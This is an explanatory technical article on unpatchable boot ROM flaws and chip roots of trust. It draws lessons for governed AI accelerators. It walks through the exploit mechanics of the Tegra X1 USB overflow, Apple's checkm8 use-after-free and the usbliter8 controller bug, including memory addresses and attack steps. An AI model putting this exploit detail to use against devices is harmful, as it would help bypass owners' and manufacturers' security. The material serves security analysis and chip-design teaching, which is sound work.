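# Unpatchable boot ROM flaws and how much of an AI chip's root of trust should be fixed for life

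## What a boot ROM does and why it cannot be changed

A boot ROM is the first code a processor runs when it powers on, and the manufacturer builds it into the silicon. The code prepares the chip just enough to find the next piece of software, checks that an authorized party signed that software, and hands over control. Phones, game consoles and AI accelerators all start this way.

The boot ROM, together with the keys and circuits it depends on, forms the chip's hardware root of trust, which every later security check relies on and nothing else checks. Nobody can rewrite a boot ROM, so an attacker cannot replace it with a version that skips the checks, and the manufacturer cannot correct a mistake in it after the chip has shipped. Researchers have found such mistakes in widely sold products, including the Nvidia Tegra X1 chip in the Nintendo Switch and several generations of iPhone, where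 the flaw is called checkm8.

### From reset to operating system

Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* outlines how a phone starts. When the user switches it on, the main processor immediately runs the boot ROM, which contains Apple's public key. Files are signed with a matching secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that a signature is genuine and that the file has not changed since it was signed. The boot ROM uses the public key to verify the bootloader, iBoot, which then verifies and starts the operating system's kernel. This sequence, in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it, is called the chain of trust. Apple describes the boot ROM as "implicitly trusted", which is accurate because no code runs earlier that could verify it.

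OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes how OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, starts up. The hardware initially marks only the boot ROM as executable, so nothing in rewritable storage can run yet. The boot ROM sets up a few peripherals and looks for the first updatable stage, called ROM_EXT, which a newer signed version can replace. Storage has two slots for this stage. The boot ROM tries the slot with the higher security version first, then tries the other if the signature check fails.

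The check begins with a manifest, a header that gives the start and end of the code, its signatures and the key to use. The boot ROM computes a digest of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code does. The signer can include device details in the digest to restrict a release to particular chips. The boot ROM then checks two signatures against the digest. One is a conventional elliptic-curve signature. The other uses a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the manufacturer can disable that second check. If the signatures pass, the boot ROM makes the first updatable stage executable and jumps to it. That stage checks the owner's bootloader in the same way, and the bootloader starts the kernel. If no valid version is found, the device does not boot.

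All of this depends on the chip having the right public key. Apple puts its key in the boot ROM. An earlier edition of OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* described the same approach, but the current design reads its keys from fuses, bits of on-chip memory that the factory can write once and never reset. OpenTitan has eight key slots, four for each signature scheme, and other fuses mark each slot as blank, provisioned or revoked. If the manufacturer discovers that someone has stolen a signing key, it can mark the key as revoked on every chip it makes from then on, without a new boot ROM. This doesn't protect chips that have already left the factory.

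Other chips keep only a hash of the key in fuses, which takes less space. In Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data center chips, the firmware file carries its own public keys. According to the CHIPS Alliance, which maintains the design, the boot ROM hashes the key information, compares the result with the value in the fuses, and stops the boot if they do not match. Without that comparison, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with a new key, include the matching public key in the file, and pass the signature check.

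Current AI accelerators follow the same pattern. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a small security processor in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs boots from its own ROM as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host computer. The driver on the host then sends it a message with the location of the next firmware, a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor authenticates and starts that firmware, which then verifies and loads the main GPU management software. The GPU's owner usually controls the host, so the signature check is what prevents the owner from loading their own firmware.

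### Mask ROM and fuses

Chip factories create circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, then treating the wafer with chemicals. In a mask ROM, the pattern on the mask includes the data. Photographs in *Two dies in one package* (2021), an article about a vintage ROM chip, show each 1 as an oval spot where the insulating oxide is thin enough for the metal above to form a transistor with the silicon below. Where the oxide is thick, there is no transistor.

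Another common method gives every bit a transistor and stores the data in the wiring. *ROM* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, shows how the chip reads such a cell. A transistor with a contact to the output line pulls that line down and reads as 0, while one without a contact leaves the line high and reads as 1. Either way, the cell has no circuit for writing. To change even one bit, the manufacturer has to pay for a new mask and produce new chips from it, a process called a respin, and the chips customers already have keep the old pattern.

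Fuses are less rigid because the factory sets them after fabrication, so two chips from the same masks can hold different keys and settings. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* states that a bit burned to 1 can never return to 0. Someone can still change a 0 to a 1 later, unless the chip blocks further programming, and for some settings that would be enough to do damage. Unburned fuses can also be useful, because they leave room to revoke a key or store a correction after the masks are final.

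### Why a chip also needs a recovery mode

The first updatable stage sits in rewritable memory, which can be empty or damaged. A new board may come off the assembly line with nothing installed, and a power cut during an update can leave an incomplete bootloader. If the boot ROM could only load valid code from storage, either event could make a working chip unusable.

Manufacturers therefore add a recovery mode, in which the boot ROM accepts software from outside, typically over USB, when normal boot fails. This mode is called RCM on Tegra chips and DFU on Apple chips. According to Apple, older devices enter DFU mode when the boot ROM cannot load the next stage, and the user then restores the device by connecting it to a computer. (Apple uses "recovery mode" for a different mode, which a later boot stage provides.) Data center chips have an equivalent. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer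 Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* lists three main duties for the boot ROM of Caliptra's companion controller, one of which includes setting up the firmware recovery interface.

Recovery requires the boot ROM to include code that runs a communication port and processes incoming messages. The boot ROM has to handle those messages before it can check any signature on what they deliver, and anyone with a cable can choose what to send. This exposes some of the most complicated code in the boot ROM to attackers, and the manufacturer cannot fix flaws in that code.

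### Two weaknesses with opposite remedies

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of design errors that engineers use as a checklist. The catalog lists both a root of trust that can be changed and a boot ROM that cannot be changed as weaknesses. Intel engineers submitted both entries on April 25, 2020.

The first, MITRE's *CWE-1326*, is titled "Missing Immutable Root of Trust in Hardware". If a chip keeps its boot code in ordinary flash memory, an attacker with a flash programmer can overwrite it with code that omits the signature check. Moving the code into ROM does not help if the public key stays in flash, because the attacker can leave the code alone and replace the key. Adding another program to verify the boot code does not help either, because that program would run first and need protection itself. An attacker who controls the first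 code controls everything after it, including any update meant to remove the attacker. MITRE therefore recommends keeping the code, the keys and settings such as the fuse that turns secure boot on in memory that permits no further writes. One of its examples comes from a deliberately flawed chip design used in a 2019 hacking competition. The "ROM" in that design had a write port, and the fix was to remove the port.

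MITRE's *CWE-1310*, "Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code", addresses the drawback that a vulnerability in ROM stays in every system already in use. It recommends secure patches that take effect at the next boot, or corrections stored in fuses, and rates both as moderately effective. Its example is a 2021 competition design with a second, patchable ROM. Both settings of the switch between the two ROMs selected the original, so the chip could never use the patched code. A broader MITRE entry, *CWE-1329*, last revised in October 2026, advises engineers to require that every component, including ROM, be updateable.

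The entries conflict less than their titles suggest. CWE-1326 is about changes by an adversary, while CWE-1310 is about corrections by the manufacturer, and CWE-1326 also calls for "authenticated and authorized updates" to ROM. But some code has to authenticate each update, and if a patch could replace that code, other code would have to check the patch. MITRE acknowledges in a note that parts of the hardware setup and of the signature verification will always be "not patchable". A designer can make the fixed part smaller but cannot remove it, so nobody can follow the advice in CWE-1329 exactly. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared specifications for data center hardware, asks for a workable division in which an immutable first stage authenticates a changeable second stage, with keys that the manufacturer can revoke or replace.

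EMB3D, MITRE's separate catalog of threats to embedded devices, covers flaws in the fixed part under *TID-220*, "Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust". Devices with such a flaw remain vulnerable after it becomes public, and their owners may have to replace them. The entry cites two cases. In the Tegra X1, the error was in the boot ROM's recovery mode, and only newly manufactured consoles could receive a fix. In the Siemens S7-1500 family of industrial controllers, every device carried the same cryptographic material, so an attacker could take the security chip from one controller and use it to produce tampered firmware that another would accept as valid.

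### Unalterable, correct and impossible to bypass

Immutable code is not necessarily secure, although descriptions of secure hardware often use "immutable" to mean "secure". Mask ROM guarantees only that nobody can alter the code, so any bug in it is permanent too. Even correct code can fail to protect the chip. In a technique called fault injection, an attacker may briefly cut the supply voltage so that the processor skips the instruction that rejects a bad signature. An attacker who has stolen the signing key does not need fault injection, because the check, working as designed, accepts firmware signed with that key.

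OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching*, a proposal for building the OpenTitan design into larger chips, splits the boot ROM in two. The base ROM verifies signatures and cannot be patched. The proposal calls for it to be fully verified, free of bugs and as simple as possible, though the design cannot enforce the absence of bugs. Code specific to each chip goes into a second ROM that can be patched, because new code for each product is more likely to contain errors.

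Nvidia's account of its AI chips covers all three properties, though not under those names. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes immutability and formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, as the foundation of a root of trust. It concludes that the GPU will "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". But it excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats it considers for the chips' confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator. "Always" is therefore too strong when an attacker can work on the chip in a laboratory.

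### When the owner is a possible attacker

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator built to enforce or prove compliance with rules that its owner may want to break. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate "guarantee processor" to such chips, which could, for example, verify their approximate location or limit the total computation used to train a model. Boot security usually protects a chip's owner from other people, but here it has to hold against the owner, who may keep the chip for years, can open it in private and can try again after every failure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that covert evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages, so companies and governments would have reason to fund attempts. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,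 Ansari (2026) expects commercial owners to look mostly for logical flaws, better-funded groups to also use voltage glitches, and states to be capable of editing the circuits themselves, but considers circuit editing impractical across thousands of chips. A boot ROM flaw is worse in this respect because the same attack can work on every chip with the same code.

The designer of such a chip must decide which code and keys to fix for life, which to leave repairable, and who may make the repairs. OpenTitan offers a starting point for the last decision by separating two roles. The Silicon Creator's keys enter the chip at manufacture, and only the Creator can sign the first updatable stage. The Silicon Owner signs everything after that stage, and this role can pass to someone else when the chip is sold. A governed AI chip needs at least this much separation, because an owner who could sign the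 first updatable stage could remove the rules. However, whoever holds the Creator's signing key can rewrite those rules on every chip that accepts that key.

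## How one unchecked length opened the Nintendo Switch

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia Tegra X1 processor. In USB recovery mode, the processor's boot ROM let a connected computer set how many bytes to copy into a small buffer, and didn't check that they would fit. If the number was large enough, the copy overwrote the boot ROM's working memory, and the computer could take control of the chip before any signature check.

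Kate Temkin, a security researcher with the Switch hacking group ReSwitched, named her exploit Fusée Gelée. The flaw it uses is CVE-2018-6242 in the public list of vulnerabilities. In her report, *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Temkin expected the flaw to affect every Tegra chip before the Tegra X2. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the US government's record, mentions some Tegra mobile processors released before 2016. The Switch's chip, the Tegra X1, was also in Nvidia's Shield TV and some Cisco products.

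### Signed commands and unsigned housekeeping

A Tegra X1 starts by running its boot ROM on a small processor separate from the main cores. The chip enters recovery mode if the boot ROM finds no valid bootloader in storage, if someone holds a particular combination of buttons at power-on, or if software sets a bit in a certain register and restarts the chip. Every device has this mode, including those the manufacturer has locked for sale.

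In recovery mode, the connected computer, called the host, sends a command with a small program, and the boot ROM loads the program into the chip's internal memory. On a locked device, the command must carry a valid signature, so in principle only the holder of the signing key can use recovery mode.

USB splits the traffic between host and device into separate channels. Recovery mode receives its commands and programs on one channel, while the control channel carries routine requests that every USB device must answer, such as those for its identity and status. Control requests are unsigned because any computer must be able to send them to any device. The mistake was in the code that handled these requests.

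### A two-byte answer

Each control request starts with an eight-byte packet that describes the operation. The last two bytes give the maximum number of bytes the host will accept in reply, up to 65,535. The USB specification requires the device to send the amount requested or the amount it has, whichever is smaller. A status reply is two bytes long, so the device should send only two bytes even if the host requests thousands.

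Temkin reconstructed the boot ROM's code from a copy extracted from a chip. To prepare a reply, the code sets a size, copies that many bytes into a USB buffer, and transmits them. When the host requests the status of the whole device, the code correctly sets the size to that of the status value. But for a status request about an endpoint, which is one channel of a USB device, it uses whatever length the host requested.

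The code takes the smaller of the two numbers, as the specification requires, but only when it decides how much to transmit, which is too late to limit the copy. In the faulty case the comparison has no effect anyway, because both numbers come from the host. Temkin found the same error in the replies to two other requests, for the device's configuration and for the setting of an interface. In most other cases the code limited the length correctly.

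The error is easy to demonstrate without taking over the chip. Temkin sent an oversized status request to an older Tegra, the T124, and received far more than two bytes.

Nvidia's programmers did guard against malicious lengths on the channel for signed commands. The boot ROM rejects any command there whose stated length is less than 1,024 bytes or too long for the available memory. The programmers apparently expected attacks on that channel and gave less attention to the routine one.

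### From the buffer to the stack

How much harm an oversized copy does depends on what lies after the buffer. On the Tegra X1 the relevant memory looks like this, with addresses in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers mark with "0x":

| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| From 0x40005000 | First USB buffer |
| From 0x40009000 | Second USB buffer |
| Just below 0x40010000 | The boot ROM's stack |
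| From 0x40010000 | Program received from the host, up to 196,608 bytes |

When one function calls another, the processor stores a return address on the stack. It continues from that address once the second function finishes, so someone who can change the address can choose what the processor runs next. On this chip the stack starts at 0x40010000 and grows downward, toward the USB buffers.

The boot ROM alternates between the two buffers, so a copy can start at either one. The distances to the end of the stack are:

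- from the first buffer, 0x40010000 − 0x40005000 = 0xB000, or 45,056 bytes
- from the second buffer, 0x40010000 − 0x40009000 = 0x7000, or 28,672 bytes

A request for 65,535 bytes is long enough that the copy can overwrite the whole stack from either buffer. The host can choose the buffer because each USB transfer switches to the other one.

An attacker also needs to control what the copy writes. The copy should read only the two-byte status value, which is itself on the stack. When the length is too large, it keeps reading upward past 0x40010000, into the program the host has just sent. If the destination is the second buffer, the bytes that land at the end of the stack come from 28,672 bytes beyond the status value, and most of that range holds data from the host. The boot ROM overwrites its return addresses with values the attacker supplied, and when the current function ends, the processor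 jumps to the attacker's program.

Even a crude limit on the copy's length would have prevented this takeover. The boot ROM receives data in blocks of 4,096 bytes, and a copy of that size from either buffer stops well short of the stack. The chip would still have sent the host some memory contents it should have kept private.

### Why the signature check did not help

The attack involves no forged signature and no stolen key. Recovery mode handles a command in this order:

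1. It receives the command, which is 680 bytes long and begins with the total length to expect.
2. It stores the program that follows, starting at 0x40010000, until the expected total has arrived.
3. It checks the signature.
4. It carries out the command.

During the second step, the boot ROM still answers control requests, because a USB device has to respond to them at any time. The attacker sends the oversized status request at this point. The host sets the expected total, so it can announce more data than it sends and keep the boot ROM waiting. The boot ROM never reaches the third step, so a longer key or a better signature scheme would have made no difference.

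The boot ROM could not finish checking the program's signature until the whole program had arrived, because the signature covers all of it. Until then, any recovery mode has to keep unverified data somewhere, but Nvidia could choose where to keep it and what the chip could do with it. The unverified program sat directly after the stack, in memory from which the processor could run code. On an OpenTitan chip, where only the boot ROM is executable until the signatures pass, an attacker with the same bug could still corrupt the stack but could not simply jump to their own program.

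The timing of the attack also exposed the chip's secrets. Before a normal boot continues, the Tegra boot ROM applies locks that hide its own code and block access to the fuses that hold keys. It applies them only after recovery mode has returned a result. The attacker takes over while recovery mode is still running, so the locks never engage and the attacker's program can read everything the boot ROM could.

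### The missing defenses

Ordinary computers have had protections against this kind of overflow for years. Temkin lists three that the boot ROM lacked:

- **Stack canaries** are secret values placed next to return addresses. The program checks the value before it returns from a function and stops if something has overwritten it.
- **Memory protection** marks regions as readable, writable or executable, so that data a stranger has sent cannot run as code.
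- **Address randomization** moves code and data to different places at each start, so that an attacker does not know which address to jump to.

Temkin suggests that Nvidia left out canaries "to reduce complexity" and save scarce memory, but she adds "ostensibly" because she was inferring the company's reasons from its code. That choice has some merit, since each feature added to a boot ROM is another chance of a permanent mistake. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019) gives a more basic reason for the lack of memory protection, which is that no operating system is running yet to enforce it. A chip can enforce memory protection in hardware, but the Tegra's boot processor runs without an active memory protection unit, according to Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a list kept by Switch researchers.

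These defenses would probably have slowed the attackers rather than stopped them, because the bug that overwrites memory also sends the contents of the stack back to the host. An attacker could have used a smaller request to learn the canary or the randomized addresses, then prepared an overwrite to match. A later version of Temkin's tool for older Tegra chips does use leaked stack data to find the right memory locations.

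Memory protection would have been harder to get around, but a known technique can do that too. The attacker strings together fragments of code already on the device instead of supplying new code. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues had to do this in the Switch's web browser, where no memory was both writable and executable. They wrote that the boot ROM attack was so easy that "it almost feels like cheating".

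Temkin recommended fixing the flaw by limiting the length in every case. The limit takes very little code, so the wish to keep the boot ROM small does not explain why it was missing.

### What an attacker gained

Temkin's exploit can load any code onto the main processor at its highest privilege level, which is normally reserved for the security monitor that guards the operating system. It can also read the boot ROM's code and the keys stored in the fuses. Restarting the console normally removes the attacker's program, but the attacker keeps any keys already copied.

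The exploit also leaves no trace on the console. The attack does not touch the built-in storage, according to *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, by fail0verflow, another hacking group that found the flaw. An owner could run Linux through the USB exploit and then restart into Nintendo's system, and the existing software would have nothing to detect.

In *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, a researcher known as plutooo recounts that two people had already extracted a root encryption key in 2017 through a different boot ROM bug, in the code that wakes the chip from sleep. Switchbrew lists a flaw in the same part of the boot ROM. When restoring memory settings, the code reads an address and a value from saved registers and writes the value to that address without checking either. As with the USB bug, the boot ROM used numbers that an attacker could set.

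Those attacks first needed a way into the running system. Plutooo and a colleague, for example, started from a flaw in the web browser and used it to reach deeper parts of the system. Nintendo could try to fix such flaws with software updates. The USB flaw worked without a second flaw, so it was useful to ordinary owners, and Nintendo had no update that could block it on consoles already sold.

### What limited the attack

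The attacker needs physical access to the USB port and a way to restart the device into recovery mode, so the flaw does not allow attacks over the internet. The exploit also has to run again at every start, because it changes only temporary memory, not the boot ROM.

Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) listed computer modules with older Tegra chips as possibly affected, but the company planned no action. It noted that the flaw matters only to customers who use secure boot, because a device that accepts unsigned software has no check to bypass.

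Cisco (2018) released an update that permanently disables recovery mode on its Tegra X1 products, even if an older software version is installed later. The faulty code is still in the chip, but attackers can no longer reach it. Nobody can use recovery mode for repairs either. Temkin had proposed no solution for devices already in consumers' hands, and The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that nothing could mitigate the flaw once a device had left the assembly line. Cisco's update shows that this was too pessimistic for at least some products.

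Neither limit offers much protection against an attacker who owns the device, since the owner has it in hand and can automate the repetition. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* how a small device hidden inside the product could repeat their attack on the Tegra X2 at every start. A data center operator with thousands of identical accelerators could spread the cost of developing such an implant over all of them.

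### How several groups found the same bug

Nvidia kept the boot ROM's code secret, and the chip blocks reads of it before the next boot stage starts. This delayed analysis of the code, but according to Bittner and colleagues, several independent researchers used voltage glitches to skip the instruction that turns on the read protection. They could then copy the code and study it.

Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues bought a Tegra X1 development kit, guessing that it had the same boot ROM as the Switch, and glitched that instead of a console. Fail0verflow had posted a demonstration of its exploit in which the console's USB port was out of view, which led the team to suspect that the flaw involved USB. They wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, to understand how recovery mode worked. They had planned to test the USB code with random input over a long period, but found the bug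 by reading the code before they got that far.

Their experience suggests that the hard part was getting the code, and that the error was fairly obvious once people could read it. Switchbrew dates the discovery to January 2018 and credits fail0verflow and a researcher called shuffle2 as the original finders. It also credits Temkin's group, several other named finders and "many others" with finding the bug independently. Fail0verflow noted that this was one of many bugs in the boot ROM, several of which more than one person had found.

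A manufacturer that relies on the secrecy of its boot ROM therefore depends on nobody ever extracting it from any device with the same chip, including the development kits it sells. It also gives up the chance that a friendly outsider will spot a mistake before production. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues also concluded that, for researchers, announcing that an exploit exists is as good as publishing it, because others then know there is something to find.

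### Two deadlines and a leak

Both groups told manufacturers before telling the public. Temkin reported the flaw to Nvidia, and Nintendo received a warning too. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in NVIDIA Tegra Chipsets Allows for Code Execution* reported that she accepted no reward. She planned to publish on June 15, 2018, or earlier if another group released an exploit first. Fail0verflow reported the flaw to Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and set a 90-day deadline that ended on April 25.

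Neither plan was followed, because someone else published the flaw on April 23. Temkin and fail0verflow then released their own work. Temkin told The Register that her agreement with Nvidia allowed for this.

Temkin argued for publishing early because, if people with bad intentions already have an exploit, silence mainly keeps the owners of affected devices from learning about the danger. A group called Team Xecuter had announced that it would sell a Switch exploit, and she believed that it had this flaw or an equivalent one. Kotaku Australia quoted her as saying that she detested the group's practices and wanted to reduce its profits. Fail0verflow had hesitated for longer because its members did not want to help people pirate games, but they decided that the bug was too obvious to stay secret.

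The usual reason to delay disclosing a flaw is to give the manufacturer time to distribute a fix. That reason is weaker for a boot ROM. The factory had burned a fuse in each Switch that blocked further corrections, so a longer delay would not have repaired consoles already sold. Nvidia's fuse patch mechanism could still correct units on the production line.

But waiting still has some value, as Cisco's case shows. Cisco released its update on June 20, about eight weeks after the leak. Until then, attackers had a working exploit and Cisco's customers had no protection. Even Temkin's original date was five days before the update. A researcher who knows of an unpatchable flaw would do well to ask each manufacturer whether it can close off access to the faulty code, and how long that would take.

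### Owners who used the break for repairs

The flaw also let people repair devices that the manufacturer had locked. In *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, Lu describes a Shield TV that would no longer boot after its owner installed an outdated configuration file. The bootloader was intact and correctly signed, but it got stuck in a loop after reading the file. Recovery mode was designed for this sort of accident, but on a Shield TV it accepts only messages signed with Nvidia's key, so only Nvidia's factories could use it.

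Lu used Temkin's exploit to turn off the signature check in recovery mode, then reinstalled the correct file with Nvidia's software tools. Nvidia had published the files needed for the repair, and only a signature was missing. The company could have supplied one by releasing a signed recovery program that installs only official software, and owners who needed to undo an accident would then have had no reason to look for an exploit.

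A similar grievance led to the discovery of a flaw in the next chip, the Tegra X2. Temkin had believed that this chip was free of the Fusée Gelée bug, and hoped that later chips would be too. In a December 2025 talk, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze described a different flaw in the X2's USB recovery mode, which affects every X2 and which nobody can patch. Katze began the work because Magic Leap had shut down the servers that its headsets needed for activation, which made working devices useless. The exploit that could rescue those headsets also runs on Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance computers, because they use the same chip.

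## How Apple's boot ROM failed twice

Since 2019, researchers have published two ways to take over Apple's boot ROM through USB, both using DFU, Apple's recovery mode. They differ from the Nintendo Switch exploit, which relied on an unchecked length that Apple's boot ROM does not have. The checkm8 exploit, published in September 2019, works on the A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. The usbliter8 exploit, published in June 2026, works on the A12 and A13, used in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 series. Together they work on every iPhone processor Apple introduced from 2011 to 2019, and they also affect some iPads, watches and other devices.

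### A pointer that outlived its buffer

The flaw behind checkm8 is a use-after-free. A program takes memory from a shared pool, called the heap, and frees it when the work is done. If the program keeps the old address and later writes to it, it may overwrite whatever is stored there by then.

Todesco (2019), in *The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates*, and a technical analysis on Habr describe how DFU normally handles its memory:

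1. When DFU starts, the boot ROM allocates a buffer of 2,048 bytes for incoming data.
2. The host announces a transfer. The boot ROM checks that the announced length fits, then copies the buffer's address into a global variable, which keeps its value until some code changes it.
3. The data arrives in packets of up to 64 bytes, and the boot ROM writes each one to the buffer.
4. After the last packet, the boot ROM moves the data to the place from which it will boot, and clears the global variable.
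5. When DFU ends, the boot ROM shuts down USB and frees the buffer. If it has not received a valid image, DFU starts again.

The boot ROM clears the global variable only after a complete transfer. A host can announce a transfer, stop partway and tell the device to leave DFU, so the boot ROM skips the fourth step. It frees the buffer, but the variable still points to it. When DFU starts again and the host sends more data, the boot ROM writes it to the old address.

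Apple's programmers knew the standard precaution of erasing a pointer as soon as the program frees the memory it points to. The code that closes DFU does this, as haiyuidesu shows in *About the checkm8 exploit*. But the boot ROM kept one copy of the buffer's address in the DFU code and another in the general USB code. The closing code erased only the DFU copy, though erasing the other would have taken one more line.

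As with the Tegra X1, all of this happens before the boot ROM checks a signature.

### Two minor bugs that were serious together

On most of the affected chips, the steps above do no damage by themselves. The boot ROM does the same things in the same order every time, so when DFU restarts, the new buffer has the same address as the old one, and the outdated pointer happens to be correct. Todesco notes that the chip does not crash, so a test that only looked for crashes would have missed the error.

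The A8 and A9 are exceptions. On those chips another bug leaves a record in the heap each time a host aborts DFU, and that record changes where later data goes.

For most of the other chips, axi0mX, the researcher who published checkm8, needed different data left in memory. When the boot ROM shuts down USB, it cancels any waiting requests. For some of them, it creates an empty closing packet that it never sends or frees. This memory leak leaves the packets in the heap when DFU restarts.

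The boot ROM places each new item in the smallest free gap that can hold it. An attacker can shape the gaps by choosing which requests leak, and so move the next buffer to a different address. The old address then falls among the boot ROM's records of USB requests. Each record contains the address of a function to run when the request is finished. The attacker replaces that address with one of their choosing, and the boot ROM jumps to it.

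A programmer who found only the leak could reasonably have ignored it, since it wastes a few dozen bytes in a program that usually runs for a moment and then hands over control. The use-after-free also looked harmless, because the pointer always turned out to be right. A team working on ordinary software can leave such bugs for the next release, but boot ROM developers need to treat every memory error as exploitable, even if nobody can think of an exploit.

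The attack also became easier to carry out. Two other researchers, littlelailo and Siguza, used a hobbyist circuit board to send the incomplete transfers, because a normal computer's USB software tries to complete any transfer it starts. Axi0mX found a way to make an ordinary computer abort a transfer midway, retrying if necessary. For most of the affected chips, an attacker then needed only a computer and a cable.

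### How a change to iBoot exposed the boot ROM

Axi0mX found the use-after-free in the summer of 2018 by studying iBoot, the updatable bootloader that the boot ROM starts. According to Habr, he was comparing a version from the iOS 12 beta with an earlier one, a technique called patch diffing. Manufacturers rarely explain their security fixes in detail, but a comparison shows which functions changed, and a new line that clears a pointer suggests that the old version did not clear it.

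The boot ROM is in effect a reduced version of iBoot, and the two share most of their code, including the USB code. Apple could update iBoot on every phone but could not change the boot ROM, so the iBoot update gave researchers a clue to a flaw that remained in every iPhone then on sale. Apple may have made the change as a deliberate security fix or as routine cleanup, but researchers would have seen the same clue either way.

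Someone had already leaked Apple's source code for iBoot and the boot ROM in February 2018, and the Habr analysis relied on it. On the day axi0mX released checkm8, littlelailo published his own description of the same bug and said he had found it in March.

Manufacturers have good reasons to share code between a boot ROM and a bootloader. Shared code gets more use and testing, and writing a second USB driver could introduce more mistakes. But if someone finds an error after the chips have shipped, the manufacturer must either correct the bootloader, which points attackers to the same error in the boot ROM, or leave a known flaw in software it could have repaired.

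Fixing the bootloader is usually still the better choice, since the flaw exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. But the manufacturer should first check whether the boot ROM contains the same code. If it does, the manufacturer should assume that the update will make the boot ROM flaw public the day it is released, and have its response ready by then. Including the fix among many unrelated changes may delay discovery. A maker of governed AI chips would have less time than Apple did, because it has to deliver every firmware update to the owners who might want to break the chip.

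### Twenty-four bytes back

Paradigm Shift, a company that develops phone-hacking tools for government customers, published usbliter8 on June 18, 2026. The company's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the underlying hardware error to the USB controller, a circuit that Apple licensed from the chip design company Synopsys.

The controller writes incoming data into memory without involving the processor, a method called direct memory access. Apple's driver, the code that operates the controller, puts a starting address into one of the controller's registers. After storing each packet, the controller increases that address by the number of bytes it wrote.

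Each control request opens with an eight-byte setup packet, and the controller's buffer has room for three of these in a row. When a fourth arrives, the controller should return to the start of the buffer, which it does by subtracting 24 from the current address. This works as long as each of the three packets was eight bytes long.

However, the controller also accepts packets that are too short, and it stores data in units of four bytes. Three short packets move the address forward by only 12 bytes, and the controller still subtracts 24:

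| Three setup packets | Forward | Back | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 8 bytes each | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Short, stored as 4 bytes each | 12 | 24 | −12 |

The next packet lands 12 bytes before the start of the buffer. Each time an attacker repeats this, the address moves back another 12 bytes, so 100 rounds reach 1,200 bytes before the buffer. The attacker also chooses the packets' contents, and so can overwrite whatever the boot ROM keeps there.

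The designer could have stored the starting address and copied it back, or had the controller reject any setup packet that was not eight bytes long. Subtracting a constant works only if every host follows the specification. The Tegra X1's boot ROM also relied on a number it could have calculated, but that mistake was in software.

Even a flawless review of Apple's boot ROM code might have missed this, because the code assumed that the controller worked as documented. A mathematical proof that the code was correct would have relied on the same assumption, unless its model of the controller included short packets. Paradigm Shift believes the bug is inherent in the Synopsys design and could affect many other devices, but only under specific circumstances.

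### Why the chips before and after escaped

Paradigm Shift found that the A11 is not vulnerable, because its USB driver writes the original address back into the register after every packet, which keeps the controller's error from building up. The driver in the A12 and A13 does not include this step. The step would be unnecessary if the controller worked properly, so a programmer tidying up the driver could easily have removed it.

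Those two chips had another circuit that could have stopped the attack. The circuit, which Apple calls the DART, sits between the USB controller and memory and can restrict which addresses the controller reaches. While the A12 and A13 run their boot ROM, the DART is in bypass mode and lets every write through. From the A14 onward, the boot ROM appears to configure the DART correctly. The controller may still calculate the wrong address, but the DART blocks it from writing to the memory an attacker needs.

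Either safeguard would have been enough. The A11 has the safer driver and the A14 has the working DART, but the chips between them have neither. Apple shipped the A14 in 2020, almost six years before the exploit became public. It did not need to know about the controller bug to include a working DART, because limiting what a peripheral can reach is good practice. The designer of a new boot ROM can likewise restrict every component that writes to memory on its own before any outside data arrives.

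### What pointer authentication changed

On the A12, an attacker who can write before the buffer only needs to overwrite a return address on the USB code's stack, which lies a short distance before the buffer in memory. The processor jumps to the new address when the boot ROM next switches back to the USB code.

Apple added a defense against this, called pointer authentication, in the A13's boot ROM. The processor attaches a short cryptographic code to an address before storing it and checks the code before using the address again. An attacker who replaces the address can't produce the matching code. Temkin had listed a simpler protection for return addresses among those the Tegra X1 lacked.

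Paradigm Shift observed that the boot ROM protected only the return addresses on the stack, so its researchers attacked other data. They also had to work around the heap's checksums, which reveal tampering. The boot ROM manages the DART using a record stored just before the USB buffer. When DFU ends, the cleanup code follows addresses in this record and writes a few fixed values to them. By changing the record, the researchers could choose where those writes went. They used one to stop the chip from restarting after a crash, so that they could carry out the remaining steps. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, the final step was to overwrite an interrupt handler, the code that a processor runs when a device signals for attention.

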